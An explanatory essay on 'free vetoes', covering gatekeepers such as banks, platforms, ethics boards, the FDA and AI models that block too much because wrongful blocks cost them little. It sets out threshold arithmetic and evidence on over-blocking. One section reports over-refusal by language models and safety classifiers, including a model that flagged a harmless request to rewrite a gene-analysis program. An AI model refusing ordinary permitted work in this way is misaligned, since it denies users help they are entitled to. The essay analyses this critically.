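# Free vetoes: why gatekeepers block too much, how users evade them, and how refusal can be given a cost

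## What a free veto is and where it is found

A free veto is the power to block a request when the blocker bears little or none of the harm from blocking wrongly. Many institutions have something close to one. A bank can close an account, a video site can take down an upload, an ethics board can hold up a medical study, and an AI model can decline to answer a question. Society gives them this power to stop harm and tends to blame them when harm gets through, but often nobody blames them for stopping something harmless. The worry is that these gatekeepers block too much, and that the people they block find workarounds that leave everyone less safe.

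A small case from about April 2016 shows most of this pattern. Arman Ghorbani of Los Angeles owed a friend his share of a Persian New Year party. He tried to pay through Venmo, a payment app owned by PayPal, with a description something like "Persian New Year Celebration", and Venmo rejected the payment. According to The Fiscal Times, he tried again with the words "Iran", "Iranian" and "Persian", and Venmo flagged that payment too. He then made up the description "Hookers and hard drugs!", as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *Man Claims App Blocked Payment Because He Used Word 'Persian'*, and the payment went through.

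Venmo was looking for breaches of US sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps a list of people, groups and countries that Americans may not pay, which was 963 pages long at the time. The agency leaves payment companies to screen everyday payments, and fines those that let a forbidden one through. The Fiscal Times reported that penalties could then reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher, and up to $1 million per transaction under another law. PayPal had already paid almost $8 million in 2015 to settle allegations over transfers to Cuba, Iran and Sudan, according to BuzzFeed News' *US Sanctions Mean Paying For Cuban Sandwiches On Venmo Is Complicated*.

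Turning down Ghorbani's party money did Venmo little harm beyond annoying one customer. Edward Hasbrouck, a consultant to the civil-liberties group The Identity Project, told The Fiscal Times that the cost of improperly blocking a transaction is "negligible", and that even customers' lawsuits are a small worry next to a single penalty. Hasbrouck is an advocate and gave no figures for the lawsuits, but fines of that size support his point without them. He also thought that software had probably matched a word in the payment and that no human at Venmo had looked at it.

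### The terms

A gatekeeper is a person, office, program or model whose approval a request needs before it can proceed. Its veto is its power to withhold that approval. A gatekeeper can err by stopping a harmless request, which is a wrongful block (a false positive in statistics), or by letting a harmful one through, which is a miss (a false negative).

Any gatekeeper that judges on incomplete information will block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. Without better information, it can only reduce one error by increasing the other, which it does by moving its blocking threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which it blocks. If its estimates are accurate, blocking requests right at a 1% threshold stops 99 harmless ones for every harmful one. For requests at a 50% threshold, the ratio is one to one. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Blocking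 99 harmless requests to stop one harmful one might be justified if the harmful one is for help with a nerve agent, but it is absurd if the requests are for pizza money.

Over-blocking means blocking at a lower threshold than the consequences for everyone affected would justify, so a single mistake doesn't prove it. Venmo plainly blocked Ghorbani's payment wrongly, but to show that it over-blocked, we would want to know how many real breaches the filter caught and how many innocent payments it stopped. The same sort of filter stopped a payment to a dog walker because the dog's name, "Dash", resembled "Daesh", another name for the Islamic State group, and it held up BuzzFeed staff who were splitting the bill for Cuban sandwiches. Bourse & Bazaar's *For Payment Service Venmo, 'Persian🍕' Raises Alarms* adds that nobody could open a Venmo account without a US bank account and a US mobile number,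 so hardly anyone in Iran could have used the app. All of this makes a word like "Persian" look like weak evidence of a sanctions breach, but it doesn't tell us how many payments were blocked rightly or wrongly.

Evasion is any response to a block that gets the request served outside the gatekeeper's view or judgement. Handing the friend cash would have kept the payment out of Venmo's view. Ghorbani instead evaded Venmo's judgement, because the money still moved through Venmo but the filter assessed a sentence that had nothing to do with the payment. Neither complaining to the gatekeeper nor giving up is evasion. Ghorbani also complained, and said afterwards that Venmo had agreed to refine its filter.

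### Four settings

Bank compliance departments check customers and their transactions for signs of money laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions breaches. They can stop a payment, report it to the government or close the account. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a US bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect, for example, that the money comes from crime. Failing to report may break the law, while the bank is protected from liability to anyone for reporting. That protection covers the report but does not mention closing the customer's account. The bank can therefore be fined for missing a crime, which also harms the victims, while most of the harm from a wrongful block falls on the customer. In 2008, Hasbrouck's bank locked his checking account when he tried to log in from Syria. The lock stopped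 his deposits and bill payments, and he nearly lost an insurance policy before an hours-long phone call resolved the problem.

Even so, a bank that closes a good account gives up the income from it, and regulators have begun to add to that cost. In October 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was taking action against the nine largest US national banks over "debanking", the closing or refusing of accounts, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026). Customers can still find it hard to contest a closure. US banks are allowed to explain why they closed an account, provided they do not reveal that they filed a suspicious activity report, but they need not do so. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, wants regulators to require it.

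Online platforms check what their users post, using automated filters and complaints from outsiders, and can remove or block it. The lopsided incentive is clearest in copyright. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitations on liability relating to material online*, a site that hosts users' uploads is protected from damages only if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after a copyright owner notifies it of a claimed infringement. If it removes something in good faith that turns out not to infringe, it generally isn't liable to anyone, and the user and the audience bear the loss. However, when the site acts on such a notice, it must tell the user, and if the user formally objects, it must restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court.

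Outside copyright, American law generally protects platforms both when they remove posts and when they leave them up. The U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, better known as Section 230, frees platforms from civil liability for removing in good faith whatever they consider objectionable. It also bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. For much ordinary speech, a platform therefore risks little liability whether it wrongly removes a post or wrongly leaves it up, so having a free veto does not push it to use that veto. The legal pressure to remove posts arises where the protection for leaving them up does not apply, as with copyright, federal crimes and certain sex-trafficking claims.

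Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are a newer kind of gatekeeper, and a request to one can fail in two places. One is the model itself, which can refuse, meaning that it answers by declining to help. Refusals come more from training than from any written list of forbidden topics. In training by reward, the model produces answers, people or another program score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. At this stage, the developer's priorities reach the model only through the scores. If a harmful answer loses many points and declining a harmless question loses almost none, training will push the model to decline any question that looks at all like a dangerous one. This over-blocking of harmless requests by a language model is called over-refusal.

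The other place is a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that has learnt from labelled examples to sort requests or answers into harmful and harmless, and can block the harmful ones. Typically it gives each request a score, which can be read as an estimated probability of harm, and the developer picks the threshold above which it blocks. With a lower threshold, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but wrongly blocks more harmless ones, because it is no better at telling a poisoner from a toxicologist.

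A model or classifier has no money or reputation to lose, so the incentive to block depends on what its developer stands to lose. A miss could hurt a great many people and would bring the developer blame, lawsuits and regulators. A wrongful block wastes the user's time and loses the developer some of the user's goodwill, which may be worth quite a lot. When the genomics researcher Rob Patro asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to help rewrite a gene-analysis program in another programming language, the system immediately flagged the request and offered to pass it to an older model. Patro (2026) described this publicly in *Fable is not a useful model* and explained why he thought the model was of no use for research-level computer science. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.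 Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that by August 2026 the company had cut those blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Anthropic would have had little reason to do this if wrongful blocks did it no harm.

Ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, examine plans for research on human beings before it starts. IRBs can approve a study, demand changes or refuse. They can also suspend a study already under way, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* requires them to state their reasons. Their veto is unusually firm. Under the Code's *Review by institution*, which covers research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, university officials may not approve a study that the board hasn't approved, though they may turn down one that it has.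 When a board misses a danger, participants' health suffers, and regulators may shut down the institution's research. Crawford (2023) quotes the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander as saying that institutions that survived such shutdowns "resolved to never again do anything even slightly wrong".

When a board wrongly blocks a study, the researcher loses out, and so do future patients, who will never know that it might have helped them. Dissatisfied researchers usually cannot go elsewhere. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that universities mostly require their researchers to use the in-house board, and concludes that such boards "face no pressure to improve". People also blame boards for outcomes that no review could rule out. Approval means that a group of reasonable people found the study acceptable to offer, the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch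 told Undark (2024), and is "not a promise that you're going to be protected against bad things happening". Publication review creates much the same incentives. An office reads a manuscript before release, perhaps for state secrets or for details that could help someone build a weapon, and may hold it back. People will ask who cleared a dangerous detail that gets out, but when the office holds back a harmless paper for a year, the author and would-be readers bear the delay.

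### The claim as a chain

The case against free vetoes runs through four links, each of which is supposed to lead to the next:

1. Blocking is cheap for the gatekeeper, compared with letting harm through.
2. So the gatekeeper blocks too much.
3. So people evade.
4. So protection suffers.

Any step in this appealing chain can fail, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. In the case of Ghorbani's party money, most of the steps happen within a few minutes.

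Hardly any veto is entirely free. Banks forgo fees, AI developers lose customers, and a platform that ignores a user's formal objection can lose its legal protection for the removal. A gatekeeper's incentives depend on how its losses from wrongly blocking compare with its losses from wrongly allowing, and they are skewed if that balance is different for everyone else. A gatekeeper that loses little by blocking doesn't always block too much. If the possible harm is grave enough, it is right to block even when the harm is very unlikely.

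Gatekeepers also turn people away for reasons other than fear of letting in someone they should have refused. Banks, for example, sometimes drop whole groups of customers to avoid risk instead of managing it, a practice called de-risking. The Council of Europe's *De-risking* lists worries about profitability and reputation among the causes, alongside heightened regulatory expectations. So a wave of closed accounts does not by itself show that banks are responding to lopsided penalties, since some of those customers may just have been unprofitable.

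People who are blocked sometimes give up rather than look for a way around. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes how he and three other doctors wanted to test whether their hospital's questionnaire for bipolar disorder worked. The ethics board never refused outright, but the four gave up after adding up the hundreds of hours it would take to document compliance with its demands. The whole loss was the missing study, and as far as Alexander knows, the hospital still uses the questionnaire without knowing whether it works. Gatekeepers do expect evasion, at least in payments. Venmo would not tell Bourse & Bazaar which words set off its filter, saying users might then find a way around it. The secrecy also leaves honest users unable to tell what to avoid.

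The step from evasion to weaker protection is the least obvious of the four. Ghorbani's false description did no harm in itself, because the party was innocent however it was described. Evasion weakens protection when it takes away something the gatekeeper needed, such as a truthful record, or when it moves harmful requests along with harmless ones to a place where nobody is checking. In finance, the Council of Europe warns that closing accounts can force people into "less regulated or unregulated channels", where money is harder to trace. Elisa de Anda Madrazo, president of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the standards against money laundering, makes the converse point in a FATF statement that bringing more people into formal finance shrinks the informal markets in which criminals and terrorists hide. Both explanations are plausible and come from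 bodies with good reason to know the field, but neither includes a measurement of how much money moves this way or how much crime the closed accounts would otherwise have carried.

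## How the cost of each error sets the point at which a gatekeeper blocks

Suppose a gatekeeper puts the probability that a request is harmful at p. Call the cost of a miss M and the cost of a wrongful block B. If the gatekeeper passes the request, the expected cost is pM, because the request does M worth of harm with probability p and otherwise does none. If the gatekeeper blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − p)B, because the request was harmless with probability 1 − p. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p)B is less than pM, which rearranges to:

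p > B / (B + M)

The right-hand side is the blocking threshold. It is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block. As B falls towards zero, so does the threshold, and a gatekeeper that loses nothing by blocking does best for itself by stopping every request with any chance of harm.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version of this rule for programs that sort cases into two classes. The rule assumes that a wrong label always costs more than the right one. If labelling a harmless case harmful costs nothing extra, the best policy is to label everything harmful, which is the free veto in its pure form. Elkan also points out that multiplying all the costs by the same number changes no decisions, so a gatekeeper that bears a hundredth of the harm from both errors will decide as well as one that bears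 all of it.

The threshold can also differ from one request to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing an honest purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent purchase and earns 2% of the amount if it approves an honest one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 purchase only if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 purchase if the chance is above about 4%.

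### A worked example

Suppose a gatekeeper receives 10,000 requests. Of these, 9,000 are low-risk, with a 0.005% chance of harm each, 900 are doubtful, at 0.5%, and 100 are high-risk, at 10%. Counting everyone affected, allowing a harmful request causes a loss of 1,000 units, and blocking a harmless one causes a loss of 10. Blocking is the better choice when the chance of harm exceeds 10/1,010, or just under 1%. The gatekeeper should therefore block only the 100 high-risk requests.

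That policy still costs 5,850 on average. Allowing the low-risk requests lets through an average of 0.45 harmful ones, which cost 450, and allowing the doubtful requests lets through 4.5, which cost 4,500. Blocking the high-risk requests stops 90 harmless ones, which costs 900.

Now suppose the gatekeeper counts each wrongful block as a cost of 0.1 instead of 10. Its threshold drops to about 0.01%, so it blocks the doubtful requests as well. The cost it counts falls from 4,959 to about 549, but the total cost to everyone rises to 10,305. The extra blocks prevent 4.5 misses, which saves 4,500, but they also wrongly stop 895.5 requests, which costs 8,955.

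| Policy | Misses | Wrongful blocks | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 14.95 | 0 | 14,950 |
| Block the 100 high-risk requests | 4.95 | 90 | 5,850 |
| Block the doubtful requests too | 0.45 | 985.5 | 10,305 |
| Block everything | 0 | about 9,985 | about 99,850 |

The gatekeeper that blocks too much is still better than no gatekeeper, so the example does not support abolishing vetoes. Only a gatekeeper that blocks everything does worse than having none, and it does almost seven times worse.

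The gatekeeper also doesn't need to bear the full cost of a wrongful block to decide well. It will pass the doubtful requests as long as it bears more than about 5 for each wrongful block, which is half the real cost. A penalty for wrongful blocks could therefore be well below the real cost and still fix the problem, though a token penalty would not.

### Errors that nobody sees

When a gatekeeper passes a harmful request, the harm often comes to light, and somebody may trace it back to that decision. If the gatekeeper blocks a request, the money never moves or the experiment never happens, so usually nobody learns whether it would have done any harm. In the example, the over-blocking gatekeeper's files would list 1,000 blocks without showing which 985 or so were harmless, so the gatekeeper could count all 1,000 as successes.

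The errors a gatekeeper learns about are therefore mostly misses, and each one is a reason to lower its threshold for blocking. This could mislead even a gatekeeper that cared about both kinds of error. Suppose it believes that a certain kind of request carries a 5% risk when the true figure is 0.005%. If it blocks every such request, it won't discover its mistake unless it investigates some of them in another way. Otherwise, it would have to let a sample through.

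So a block also loses a chance to learn. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) compare two treatments. One is known to work half the time. The other is new, and its success rate could equally well be anything from zero to 100%, so the best guess is also half. A patient who takes the known treatment twice can expect one success. A patient who tries the new one first, then repeats it if it works and switches if it fails, can expect about 1.08. The gain comes from what the first try reveals, and that information could also help thousands of later patients. Viscusi and Zeckhauser add that the first patients must themselves expect to benefit. The argument also relies on being able to stop after a bad result, so it gives little reason to pass a request that might start an epidemic.

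Some people never apply to a gatekeeper because they expect a refusal. For *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), the political scientists Carpenter and Ting had reliable clinical development records for 16,723 drugs. Companies had submitted only 2,789 of them, about a sixth, to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many of the others presumably didn't work or were still in development. But if a company drops a good drug because it fears the regulator, there is no rejection to count. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a demanding regulator also discourages companies from submitting their worst products, and a list of rejections doesn't show that benefit either.

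### Drug approval

The FDA must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, and scholars have long treated the agency as the standard example of a gatekeeper that fears approving a harmful product more than blocking a good one. Either error can kill many people. In 2004 Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, suggested that people's use of Vioxx instead of similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. Critics of the FDA's delays point to beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. William Wardell estimated that the delay of one beta-blocker, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year.

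Carpenter and Ting report both estimates, but caution that Wardell's lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no replication. Researchers can use prescriptions and medical records to compare people who took Vioxx with people who took something else, but they can't identify the patients whom alprenolol would have saved, so the evidence on harm from withholding a drug is weaker.

Carpenter and Ting faced the same difficulty, so their statistics cover only bad approvals. Half of a sample of 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985 needed serious new warnings after approval, and about 6% of drugs approved from 1984 onwards were later withdrawn in at least one highly developed country. They judged it "almost impossible" to count good drugs that were rejected everywhere, and suggested measuring delays instead.

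Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the FDA gives far too much weight to the harm from drugs it approves. In the early 1980s they ran a training programme for FDA officials and asked the officials why they wouldn't act on their best estimates of a drug's risk when the evidence was uncertain. The officials most often answered that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. That drug, taken for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in Europe, but the FDA had never approved it for that use.

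In a separate study, Viscusi asked 91 state judges to imagine running a drug company that could sell only one of two contrast agents for medical scans. The old one killed one patient in 100,000. The new one was otherwise identical, and the best estimate was that it killed one in 150,000, but scientists disagreed about the figure. Fifty-seven percent of the judges chose the old drug even though they expected it to kill more people, mostly because they thought a known risk would bring less liability. This is good evidence that fear of blame can distort a decision, although judges imagining themselves as executives are in a quite different position from FDA reviewers.

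Viscusi and Zeckhauser would count a death caused by a drug the same as a death from not having it. Leaving money aside, a patient should then take any drug that is more likely to save them than to kill them. Someone who thought deaths caused by a drug were 1.5 times as bad would need at least a 15% chance of rescue to accept a 10% chance of being killed. They give the example of Zeckhauser's wife, Sally, who had advanced breast cancer. Her doctors said that a bone marrow transplant killed 4% of patients and that they didn't like doing it. The couple had to ask how much it would improve her chances of survival, and the doctors reluctantly guessed 10 percentage points. She had the transplant and was healthy 19 years later.

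All this makes excessive caution plausible but does not show how much of it there is. Viscusi and Zeckhauser acknowledge that the FDA's methods of weighing risks are hard to observe and that its conservative biases are "not well documented". They report that the median review time for ordinary drugs fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003, after Congress introduced fees and review deadlines. One study they cite found that the United States no longer clearly lagged behind other countries.

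It is more useful to ask how strict the FDA should be for each disease, as Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) did in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* for 25 of the leading causes of early death in the United States. By convention, a drug trial allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. Unlike with the blocking threshold above, a higher percentage here means a looser gate. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that a drug had a 50% chance of working. They set the cost of approving a useless drug with side effects at 0.07 per patient for every disease. They set the cost of rejecting a drug that works equal to the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and disability, which ranged from 0.04 for chronic kidney disease to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. They then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected cost.

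The usual 2.5% was too strict for 20 of the diseases and too lax for the other five. The best figure for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, because patients who will soon die without treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

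The figure for pancreatic cancer is probably too high, because it treats the full severity of the disease as the harm done by rejecting an effective drug, and few drugs remove the whole burden of a disease. A uniform figure for side effects is also crude. The ordering of the diseases is more believable than the exact percentages, and it is enough to show that a single standard is likely to be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others.

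Better information can reduce both kinds of error. A conventional trial typically has about an 80% chance of passing a drug that works as well as its designers hoped, so it wrongly blocks about one in five such drugs. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's best designs, that chance was above 98% for every disease but one. Their ideal prostate cancer trial passes fewer useless drugs and rejects fewer good ones than a conventional trial by enrolling about 2,400 patients in each arm. A conventional trial with a 90% chance of passing a good drug would need about 1,350.

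The FDA may be moving towards part of this approach. According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the agency has drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which formally combine new results with what researchers knew beforehand. Such trials would help estimate the probabilities, but somebody would still have to put a cost on each error.

### When only the refused complain

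Patients hurt by an approved drug can complain, but those who needed a rejected drug may never have heard of it. Many officials face the opposite situation. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models an official who decides whether to grant something like a green card or a medical procedure. Every applicant wants it, whether or not they are entitled to it. Applicants who are wrongly refused complain, but those who wrongly receive the benefit keep quiet. The official's superior investigates some decisions and penalises any mistakes.

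Suppose an official whose judgement is right 80% of the time believes that an applicant should be refused. If she refuses, she has a 20% chance of being wrong, and then the applicant complains, the superior investigates and she is penalised. If she approves against her own judgement, she has an 80% chance of being wrong, but nobody will complain. If her superior checks a fifth of all approvals, her risk of a penalty is only 16%, so she is safer giving in. With the investigation costs that Prendergast uses for illustration, a fifth is the rate of checking that would suit the superior best if the official were honest. On those costs, efficient checking leaves the official better off giving in, however accurate her judgement.

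The superior can make refusing less dangerous for officials by ignoring some complaints, even valid ones. Checking more approvals also helps, as does making officials wait until they are surer. All of these measures hurt applicants. Prendergast finds that such an organisation refuses people more often than it would if it could trust its officials to be honest. In his main example, it also investigates more cases but corrects fewer mistakes. Prendergast (2016) later argues in *Bureaucratic Responses* that bureaucracies ignore the most credible complaints.

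This is theory, supported mainly by anecdotes such as a press report that American tax auditors became timid under closer oversight. Still, it suggests that gatekeepers avoid whichever error is more likely to get them into trouble, rather than being cautious by nature. Ghorbani's dealings with Venmo suggest that a complaint works only if somebody with power over the gatekeeper acts on it. A complaints procedure backed by penalties is an obvious remedy for a free veto, but if nobody is watching for misses, it can lead the gatekeeper to approve everyone.

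### Several gates in a row

Many requests need more than one approval. If each of n gatekeepers wrongly blocks a fraction f of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, the share of harmless requests that passes all of them is (1 − f)^n. If f is 5%, 95% of harmless requests pass one gatekeeper, 77% pass five and 60% pass ten. Each of the ten gatekeepers can defend its own 5% error rate, but no one is accountable for the 40% of harmless requests they block between them.

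Extra gates catch more harmful requests, but each adds less than the one before. Suppose each gate catches 80% of the harmful requests that reach it. One gate misses 20%, two miss 4%, three miss 0.8% and four miss 0.16%. The fourth gate stops another 0.64% of harmful requests but also blocks another 4.3% of harmless ones. If a miss costs 1,000 and a wrongful block costs 10, as before, a single gate is worth having when at least about one request in 1,600 is harmful, while the fourth is worth adding only when at least about one in 16 is.

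Real gatekeepers rarely err independently. If five offices consult the same blacklist, they will mostly stop the same harmless requests and miss the same harmful ones, so together they will decide much as one office would, only more slowly. Still, the general effect of adding reviews is well established in theory. Carpenter and Ting summarise earlier work in which reviews in series reduce bad approvals and increase wrongful rejections, while reviews in parallel, where an applicant needs only one of several approvals, do the reverse.

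Economists call a similar problem the anticommons, in which several people hold rights to exclude others from a resource and it goes underused. It is the opposite of a commons, such as an open fishery, where nobody can keep others out and people overuse the resource. Buchanan and Yoon (2000) model the anticommons in *Symmetric Tragedies*, responding to the legal scholar Michael Heller, who had used the idea to explain disappointments in Russia's move from socialism to markets. The extreme case, according to The Wealth of the Commons' *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, is "full exclusion", where an unlimited number of people can block one another. By the arithmetic above, almost nothing would get through, however rarely each person said no.

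### When a miss would be catastrophic

A defender of strict gatekeepers could accept all this and still argue that 1,000 is far too low for M. If a miss could cause a pandemic or a terrorist attack, they could argue, almost any number of wrongful blocks is justified.

The result of the worked example depends on the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 2,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to just below 0.5% and the gatekeeper should block the doubtful requests. If a miss costs 100,000, blocking the doubtful requests as well as the high-risk ones reduces the total cost from 495,900 to 54,855. At 1,000,000, the gatekeeper should block all 10,000 requests, even though about 9,985 of them are harmless.

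With M at 100,000 and B at 10, a gatekeeper that counts both costs makes the same decisions as the earlier one with the nearly free veto. Each blocks 985.5 harmless requests to stop 14.5 harmful ones, so an outsider comparing their records could not tell which was over-blocking. A large number of wrongful blocks is therefore not proof of over-blocking, and an AI developer whose classifier deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests as a safety margin may be making the right choice.

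But even when M is catastrophic, the threshold stays above zero unless the harm is infinite, so some risks are small enough to accept. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine an arthritis drug that greatly reduces pain but gives one user in 100,000 a fatal heart attack. They suggest that a regulator might refuse it at those odds, but ask whether it should be refused at one in 10 million. At some probability the drug becomes worth having, and they think this would be true even if it only partly cleared up acne.

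M is also specific to each kind of request, so the possibility of a pandemic doesn't justify a very low threshold for questions about tax evasion. M should include only harm that the block would prevent. B can be enormous too, as it is for a dying patient whose only promising drug is under review.

Gatekeepers can also count the same fear twice, first in the cost of a miss and then in its probability. With M at 100,000, the threshold is about 0.01%, only twice the true risk of the 9,000 low-risk requests. A gatekeeper that more than doubled its risk estimates to be safe would block all 9,000 and raise the total cost from 54,855 to about 99,850. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe something similar at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which sometimes used the 95th percentile, a near-worst-case figure, for several parts of one calculation. Multiplying these figures produced an overall risk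 estimate beyond the 99th percentile.

The best way to test a claim of catastrophic risk is to calculate how bad a miss would have to be to justify the gatekeeper's blocks. Blocking a group of requests with a 0.5% chance of harm stops 199 harmless requests for every harmful one, which makes sense only if a miss is at least 199 times as bad as a wrongful block. An auditor can then ask the gatekeeper to defend that ratio. The auditor has to look at the least risky requests that the gatekeeper blocks, because an average across all blocks can hide over-blocking. The over-blocking gatekeeper in the original example stopped an average of about 68 harmless requests for every harmful one. With a miss 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, an auditor who saw only that average would have passed it.

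## Bank compliance: fines for missed suspicion, none for closed accounts

A bank that has doubts about a customer can protect itself by filing a suspicious activity report with the government, or by refusing the customer's business, either by turning down an application or by closing the account. Only refusal is a veto, because a report leaves the account open. A needless closure may leave the customer with nowhere to receive their wages, whereas a needless report gives investigators more to read but does the customer little harm unless somebody acts on it.

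The best evidence on how banks respond to fines concerns reports, which are much easier to study than closures because every report goes to an authority that can count and judge it.

### Why more reports can carry less information

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a single transfer that may or may not be money laundering. It passes through five steps:

1. The bank pays to look into the transfer and sees either a worrying sign or a reassuring one. The sign is usually right but never certain.
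2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report. A short form can't convey everything the bank knows, so a slightly odd transfer and a very suspicious one look the same.
4. The government decides how hard to investigate.
5. If it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent transfer.

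The bank files a report when the fine it expects for staying silent is larger than the cost of the report. Let c be the cost of a report, F the fine, and I the chance that the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report. The bank then reports any transfer whose probability of being laundering is above:

c / (I × F)

Like the blocking threshold, this reporting threshold falls as the penalty for a miss rises. The innocent customer's interests and the investigators' time don't affect it.

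Invented figures show how Takáts's algebraic model behaves. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its sign of laundering is right 90% of the time. About 1,080 transfers will look worrying, and 90 of those are laundering. The other 8,920 will look harmless, but ten of them are laundering. If a report costs $100 and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering, a fine of more than $24,000 is enough to make the bank report the worrying transfers. Once the fine passes about $1.8 million, the bank will report the harmless-looking ones as well.

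Suppose investigators can examine 540 transfers. If the bank reports only the worrying ones, they can examine half of the reports and will catch about 45 launderers. If it reports all 10,000, they will catch about five, the same as if they had picked transfers at random. In Takáts's model, as the fine increases, prosecutions rise at first and then fall back to where they would have been with no reports. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because it still pays for the useless reports.

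The obvious remedy is a lower fine, but if the fine is too low, the bank will stop checking transfers. Takáts's other remedy is to charge the bank a fee for each report. The table continues the example, assuming that checking a transfer costs the bank $5.

| What each report costs the bank | Fine needed before the bank checks transfers | Fine above which it reports everything it checks |
|---|---|---|
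| $100 | about $35,000 | about $1.8 million |
| 50 cents | about $11,000 | about $8,900 |
| 50 cents plus a $10 fee | about $13,600 | about $187,000 |

When reports cost $100 each, a wide range of fines works. If software cuts the cost to 50 cents, no fine works, because any fine big enough to make the bank check its transfers also makes it report all of them. A $10 fee on each report solves the problem. Takáts suggests the government could return the money to the industry, since the fee's purpose is to make banks think before filing. He also proposes a "safe harbour", a period during which supervisors promise not to fine a bank that has reported well.

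The model oddly implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The bank responds to the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. A government that takes laundering more seriously will investigate more and catch more, so a smaller fine can give the bank the same incentive. Takáts therefore thinks that the higher fines under the Patriot Act, the US law passed after the September 11 attacks, may have been a mistake.

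### Evidence from the United States

American banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Takáts compared fines, reports and prosecutions over about eight years. FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, even though estimates of the amount laundered were fairly stable.

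The model predicts this pattern, but a few years of national totals can't establish the cause. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN levied its first fines of this kind, although other laundering fines had already risen sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after September 11. And the figures count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out cases in which a report helped to convict a drug dealer of a more serious one.

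FinCEN's complaints are more persuasive, since it had to deal with the reports. In 2005 it worried that banks were trying to stay out of trouble by filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". One bank raised a false alarm about Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

### Evidence from Italy

If fear of punishment makes banks file useless reports, the quality of their reports should fall after an inspection. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, tested this on 736 banks in Italy in 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of them, and 192 inspections led to disciplinary action, from a letter of reprimand to a fine. The study measured how each inspected bank's reporting changed from the quarter before the inspection to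 the quarter after, and compared this with the change at similar banks that were not inspected.

Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates the risk of each from 0 to 5. Reports rated 3 or above rose by about 1.7 per bank per quarter, and lower-rated reports rose by about 1.6. The share of high-risk reports hardly changed.

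This result counts against a simple version of "crying wolf". If the banks had only lowered their threshold, the extra reports should have been weaker than the old ones. The mix of reports stayed steady, which suggests the banks also looked harder, as Takáts's model predicts when the pressure on a bank is too low at first. Half of the quarterly totals in the data were two reports or fewer, so many banks probably had room to improve.

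The increase came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, while other inspections had no clear effect. Some of the improvement may have been banks trying to look more diligent, a possibility Gara and colleagues acknowledge. After an inspection, banks rated a larger share of their own reports as high-risk, but the intelligence unit did not.

Supervisors don't choose banks to inspect at random, and matching them with similar banks can't fully correct for that. The researchers also worked for the Bank of Italy or its intelligence unit, which carry out the inspections. More importantly for Takáts's argument, they counted letters of reprimand together with fines, so their result is weak evidence about the very large fines that worried him.

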